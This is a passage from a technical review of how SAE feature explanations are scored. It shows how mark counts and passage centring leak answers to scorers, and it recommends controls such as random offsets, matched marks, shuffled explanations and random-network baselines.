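3. Compare the average score of each draw. If the averages differ by much more than their standard errors, look for a fault in the sampling before going further.
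4. Calculate the ICC. If it is below 0.5, treat the scores of individual features as unreliable.
5. Calculate the lift for the top-scoring features. If it is below 2, a new draw would probably select different ones.

Passing both thresholds is a minimum. A metric can repeat perfectly and still favour explanations that are too broad, as recall does.

They also list what a paper should report alongside its scores:

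- **Corpus:** its name, size and the kind of text it contains.
- **Sampling:** the number of activating passages and how the researcher chose them, such as ten from the top 100.
- **Draws:** the number of independent draws, with a single draw acknowledged as a limitation.
- **Explainer:** the model's name and version.
- **Stability:** the ICC, the lift or both.

Their list leaves out the scorer and the inactive passages. A reader also needs to know the scorer's name, version and prompt, the number of inactive passages, and whether these were random or near misses.

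## Checking that the score comes from the explanation

A score can be perfectly repeatable and still depend little on the explanation, because the way a scoring program cuts passages and marks tokens can reveal the correct answer. Repeating the test won't expose this problem. Van der Ben and colleagues found that fuzzing scores change a lot between settings, but a cue that is present in every setting adds no variation, so a study like theirs would not detect it.

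Chen looked for these cues by scoring test items with simple rules that use neither the explanation nor the words in the passage. If such a rule does as well as a language model, the model's score alone is not evidence that the explanation is good.

### Marks that give the answer away

Neuronpedia stores the results of fuzzing tests along with its explanations. Chen studied 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 randomly chosen features of a GPT-2 SAE. A typical test has 20 activating passages and five inactive ones. In each activating passage, the program marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's peak. In each inactive passage, it marks as many random tokens as the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. That average includes active tokens below the 30% cutoff, so the inactive passages end up with more marks, an average of 3.6 per passage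 compared with 1.9.

The run for feature 24047 shows what follows from this:

1. Each of the 20 activating passages has one token above the 30% cut-off, so each gets one mark.
2. Some of these passages must also contain a weaker active token, because the average number of active tokens rounds up to two. If 14 passages had one active token and six had two, for example, the average would be 1.3.
3. The program therefore marks two random tokens in each of the five inactive passages.
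4. The rule "no if there are two marks, otherwise yes" gets all 25 items right.

Chen chose this run using criteria set in advance. One was that the counting rule should have the accuracy it most often has, so a perfect result is typical. The stored runs don't include the marks, so Chen rebuilt them. The scoring program's own code produced the same marks on every item.

These are the balanced accuracies for all the GPT-2 runs and for 27 runs on Gemma-2-2B:

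| Scorer or rule | GPT-2 | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Language models, using the explanation | 0.838 | 0.794 |
| Yes unless the number of marks is the one used for inactive passages | 0.969 | 0.981 |
| Yes if there are fewer marks than the most in the run | 0.905 | 0.837 |
| Yes if the marks form one unbroken span | 0.924 | 0.730 |
| Yes if the middle token has a mark | 0.979 | 0.552 |

The counting rule has an unfair advantage because it has to be given the number of marks in the inactive passages. The rules based on the most marks in a run and on an unbroken span don't need this information. Chen thought of both after seeing the data, then tested them unchanged on 500 new GPT-2 features. They scored 0.902 and 0.913, compared with 0.844 for the language models. On Gemma, neither clearly beat the language models.

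The best possible score for a rule that uses only the number of marks depends on how much that number differs between the two groups. If $p_+(k)$ is the share of activating passages with $k$ marks and $p_-(k)$ is the share of inactive ones, then

$$\text{balanced accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2}\Big(1+\frac{1}{2}\sum_k \big|p_+(k)-p_-(k)\big|\Big)$$

For feature 24047 the sum is 2, so the limit is 1. If half of the activating passages had also contained two marks, the limit would have been 0.75. When both groups have the same distribution of marks, the limit is 0.5.

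### Passages cut around the peak

Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and the program centres them on the feature's strongest activation. The peak is on the middle token in 91.3% of activating passages. Predicting 1 for the middle token of every passage and 0 for every other token gives an average simulation score of 0.732.

A score this high is expected. If a feature fired only on the middle token of 20 passages, always with the same strength, and not at all in five others, the guess would score 0.89. The guess scores lower on real features because their activations vary in strength and often cover several tokens.

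The cues differ between tools. The Gemma runs use 127-token passages that can peak anywhere, so guessing the middle token scores only 0.003. EleutherAI's current program, delphi, no longer centres its passages by default, but it marks the same position in every inactive passage. Only 4.3% of activating passages have a mark there, so a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978. In OpenAI's mixed simulation sets, the cue is the order of the passages.

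When training passages are centred on the token that activates the feature, a model can learn to predict activation from the token's position instead of the explanation. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature, using Neuronpedia's passages and explanations for 360 features. On 100 other features it scored 0.526, while the same model trained without explanations scored 0.438. Anyone training a simulator should therefore train a second one without explanations and compare their scores.

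### Whether the scorers used the cues

A cue can only raise a score if the scorer uses it. Chen had Llama-3.1-70B score the GPT-2 fuzzing items twice, changing only the marks on the inactive passages so that they matched those on the activating ones. The counting rule, which had beaten Llama, fell from 0.969 to 0.499, while Llama's score of 0.861 fell by only 0.001. Llama must have been relying on something other than the number of marks. So when a simple rule beats the scorer, it suggests that the test is flawed but doesn't prove that the scorer exploited the flaw.

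The evidence on other scorers is less clear. Gemini 2.0 Flash was 24 percentage points less likely to accept an activating passage if its middle token had no mark. Llama's acceptance rate fell by only about 4 points on the same items, which suggests that the difficulty of judging such passages is not the only reason for Gemini's drop. Chen couldn't rescore the items with Gemini because its provider had shut it down, so he used Gemma-3-27B instead. Gemma scored 0.028 higher with matched marks, but the program couldn't read the format of a quarter of its replies.

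The cue could also distort comparisons between SAEs. In Paulo and colleagues' fuzzing results, the SAE with 131,000 features scored 0.03 higher than the one with 16,000. The counting rule scores 0.028 lower on the larger SAE, so a scorer that followed the number of marks would understate its lead. Matching the number of marks changed the gap between Llama's scores for the two SAEs by only 0.004. But Llama's scores were slightly lower for the larger SAE in Chen's version of the test, so this result can't confirm the published lead.

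Chen also used Jev's simulation scores for 49 features to test whether the position cue changes which features score highest. The features' ranking on Neuronpedia's passages had a correlation of 0.73 with their ranking on passages without the cue, and 0.51 with their ranking by how well the middle-token guess does. Chen had decided in advance to report harm only if the second correlation was clearly higher, so the test did not show any harm.

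To see whether the test could detect harm, Chen planted a cue by repeating the middle token in passages centred on the peak. The cue raised Jev's average score by 0.063, but the test detected no harm in any of 200 trials, even when half or three quarters of the features had the cue. The cue had hardly changed the ranking, so there was little harm to detect. It is still unknown whether the test would detect a real reordering, so its negative result is weak evidence that published rankings are sound.

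### Building passages without the cues

To remove the position cue, the researcher picks a random position for the peak and cuts the passage to fit. Chen's first attempt chose only among the positions available for each occurrence, which put too many peaks near the ends of the passages. Plotting the peak positions before scoring catches this mistake. Joining several centred passages into a longer one doesn't remove the cue, because the peaks are still in the middle of each piece. Guessing the middle of each piece scored 0.496, while Jev scored 0.476.

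New passages also require new activations, and a small omission when computing them can ruin the test. Chen's GPT-2 SAE needs a special token at the beginning of the text. Without it, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.082 with Neuronpedia's, compared with 0.978 with it. GPT-2 represents the first token of a text with an abnormally large vector, and if that token is an ordinary word, it receives most of the SAE's activity.

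For fuzzing, the researcher can copy the marks from each activating passage to an inactive passage of the same length. If each set of marks appears equally often in both groups, any rule based only on the marks scores exactly 0.5.

The remaining control is to shuffle the explanations, so that the scorer judges each feature's passages using another feature's explanation. Chen did this with 64-token passages cut at random offsets, usually five activating and five random ones for each of 49 features. These are the average simulation scores:

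| Prediction | Score |
|---|---|
| Jev, correct explanation | 0.331 |
| Jev, shuffled explanation | 0.013 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, correct explanation | 0.194 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, shuffled explanation | 0.019 |
| Middle token of every passage | 0.003 |
| Best single position for each feature, chosen using the true activations | 0.171 |
| Each passage's true average activation | 0.166 |

Both models clearly use the explanation. Llama still scores low, beating the best single position on only 25 of the 49 features. That baseline is hard to beat, because choosing the position requires the true activations. About 0.285 of Jev's score of 0.331 came from finding the right tokens within passages.

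Jev had scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's passages, and the drop to 0.331 might look like the effect of removing the cue. Chen checked by varying the length and the cut separately for 43 features:

| Cut | 17 tokens | 64 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Centred on the peak | 0.462 | 0.380 |
| Random offset | 0.471 | 0.385 |

Passage length accounted for almost all of the difference for Jev. Simulation scores from passages of different lengths are therefore not comparable, even with the same explanations and simulator.

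### What shuffled explanations can miss

Shuffling the explanations shows how high the score is without the right one. In Paulo and colleagues' tests, random explanations scored close to chance, including a simulation score of −0.02. When Chen shuffled the explanations for 50 GPT-2 features, Jev's detection score fell from 0.803 to 0.504.

A low score with shuffled explanations doesn't rule out that a cue is helping the scorer. Given an irrelevant explanation, a scorer may answer no to nearly everything, which gives a balanced accuracy of about 0.5 whatever the marks reveal. De Schamphelaere and colleagues' borrowed explanations, which fitted few passages of either kind, had this effect. With the right explanation, the same scorer could still use the marks to decide doubtful cases, so researchers have to remove the cues as well as shuffle the explanations.

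Shuffling is also an easy test to pass. The explanation "the word stop" is much too broad for the "stop" feature, but it would still score far higher than a random explanation.

### SAEs with random directions

A score can depend entirely on the explanation and still be poor evidence that the SAE found something the model had learned. Paulo and colleagues tested this with an untrained SAE with random directions. Its features had median scores of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection, compared with 0.76 and 0.74 for a trained SAE. An untrained SAE is a weak baseline, though, and later researchers tried stronger ones.

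Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B while holding part of each one at or near its random starting values. An SAE's encoder determines when each feature fires, and its decoder holds the directions used to rebuild the model's activity. In the "soft-frozen" version, every decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction, while the encoder trained freely.

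Korznikov and colleagues drew 200 features at random from each SAE, leaving out those that almost never fired. GPT-4o-mini described each feature from up to 15 of the passages that activated it most strongly. It then used the description to classify 50 passages that activated the feature to varying degrees and 50 random ones that didn't. The average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. They ran this test only once, so the 0.02 difference could be chance.

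This result is less surprising than it first seems, because an explanation score depends only on when a feature fires, and training could still change that in the soft-frozen SAE. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the encoder instead, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7. The score therefore seems to respond to training of the encoder, which fits the low scores of Paulo and colleagues' untrained SAE. But it can't show that the decoder directions are the ones the model uses. Near misses might also have separated the two SAEs more clearly than random inactive passages did.

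### SAEs on random transformers

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of the same models with random weights. Some copies had random weights with the same mean and variance as the trained ones, while others used the models' actual weights from before training. For each SAE, Llama-3.1-70B explained 100 randomly chosen features and scored the explanations using fuzzing and detection.

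Random weights had relatively low fuzzing scores in the smallest model, but the gap between trained and random weights narrowed as the models grew, and in the largest model their results overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a new random vector for every occurrence of every token, so that no token had a consistent representation, and scores fell to about chance.

Explanations of features from a random network may score well because each occurrence of a word such as "small" still enters the network as the same vector, and the random layers preserve enough of it for an SAE to find a feature that fires on that word. Heap and colleagues show such a feature, which the explainer described as adjectives of size and the things they describe. A description like this can predict the feature's activity quite well, even though the pattern comes from the text rather than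 from anything the network learned.

To separate simple features from more abstract ones, Heap and colleagues measured how widely a feature's activity spreads over different tokens. If $p_v$ is the share of the feature's total activation that falls on token $v$ in its strongest passages, the entropy is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

A feature that fires only on "small" has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3. In the trained models, entropy rose in later layers, and some features had both high entropy and high scores. In the random models, entropy was generally lower, and features that fired on a wider variety of tokens tended to score worse. The measure uses only the passages where a feature fires most strongly, so it can miss variety among the weaker activations.

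Both studies undermine the inference from a high average explanation score to the claim that an SAE has found the concepts a model computes with. They don't show that the scores themselves are wrong. If a feature in a random network fires on "small", the explanation "the word small" should get a high score. Heap and colleagues say explicitly that they are not claiming SAEs learn nothing extra from trained models, and Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of current evaluation methods rather than of SAEs.

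### Checks to run

Chen recommends four checks: random offsets, matched marks, simple rules and a separate within-passage score. The procedure below adds the shuffled and random controls:

1. **Cut the passages at random offsets.** Include the beginning-of-sequence token if the SAE needs it, and plot the peak positions to confirm that they are evenly spread.
2. **Match the marks.** For fuzzing, copy the marks from activating passages to inactive ones of the same length.
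3. **Score the items without the explanation.** Try rules based on the number of marks, a fixed position and the order of the passages. They need no model calls, and they also work on published test items. Report the best result beside the scorer's.
4. **Shuffle the explanations.** Score the same items again, on a subset of features if cost is a problem. Yes-or-no tests should give about 0.5 and simulation about 0.
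5. **Split the simulation score.** Report the within-passage correlation and the passage length.
6. **Add random baselines if the claim is about what the model learned.** Train the same kind of SAE on a randomised copy of the model, and train versions with a frozen encoder or decoder on the real one. Use the same explainer, scorer and sampling for all of them. Korznikov and colleagues recommend several training runs where possible, and judging the gap on each metric separately instead of giving a single pass or fail.
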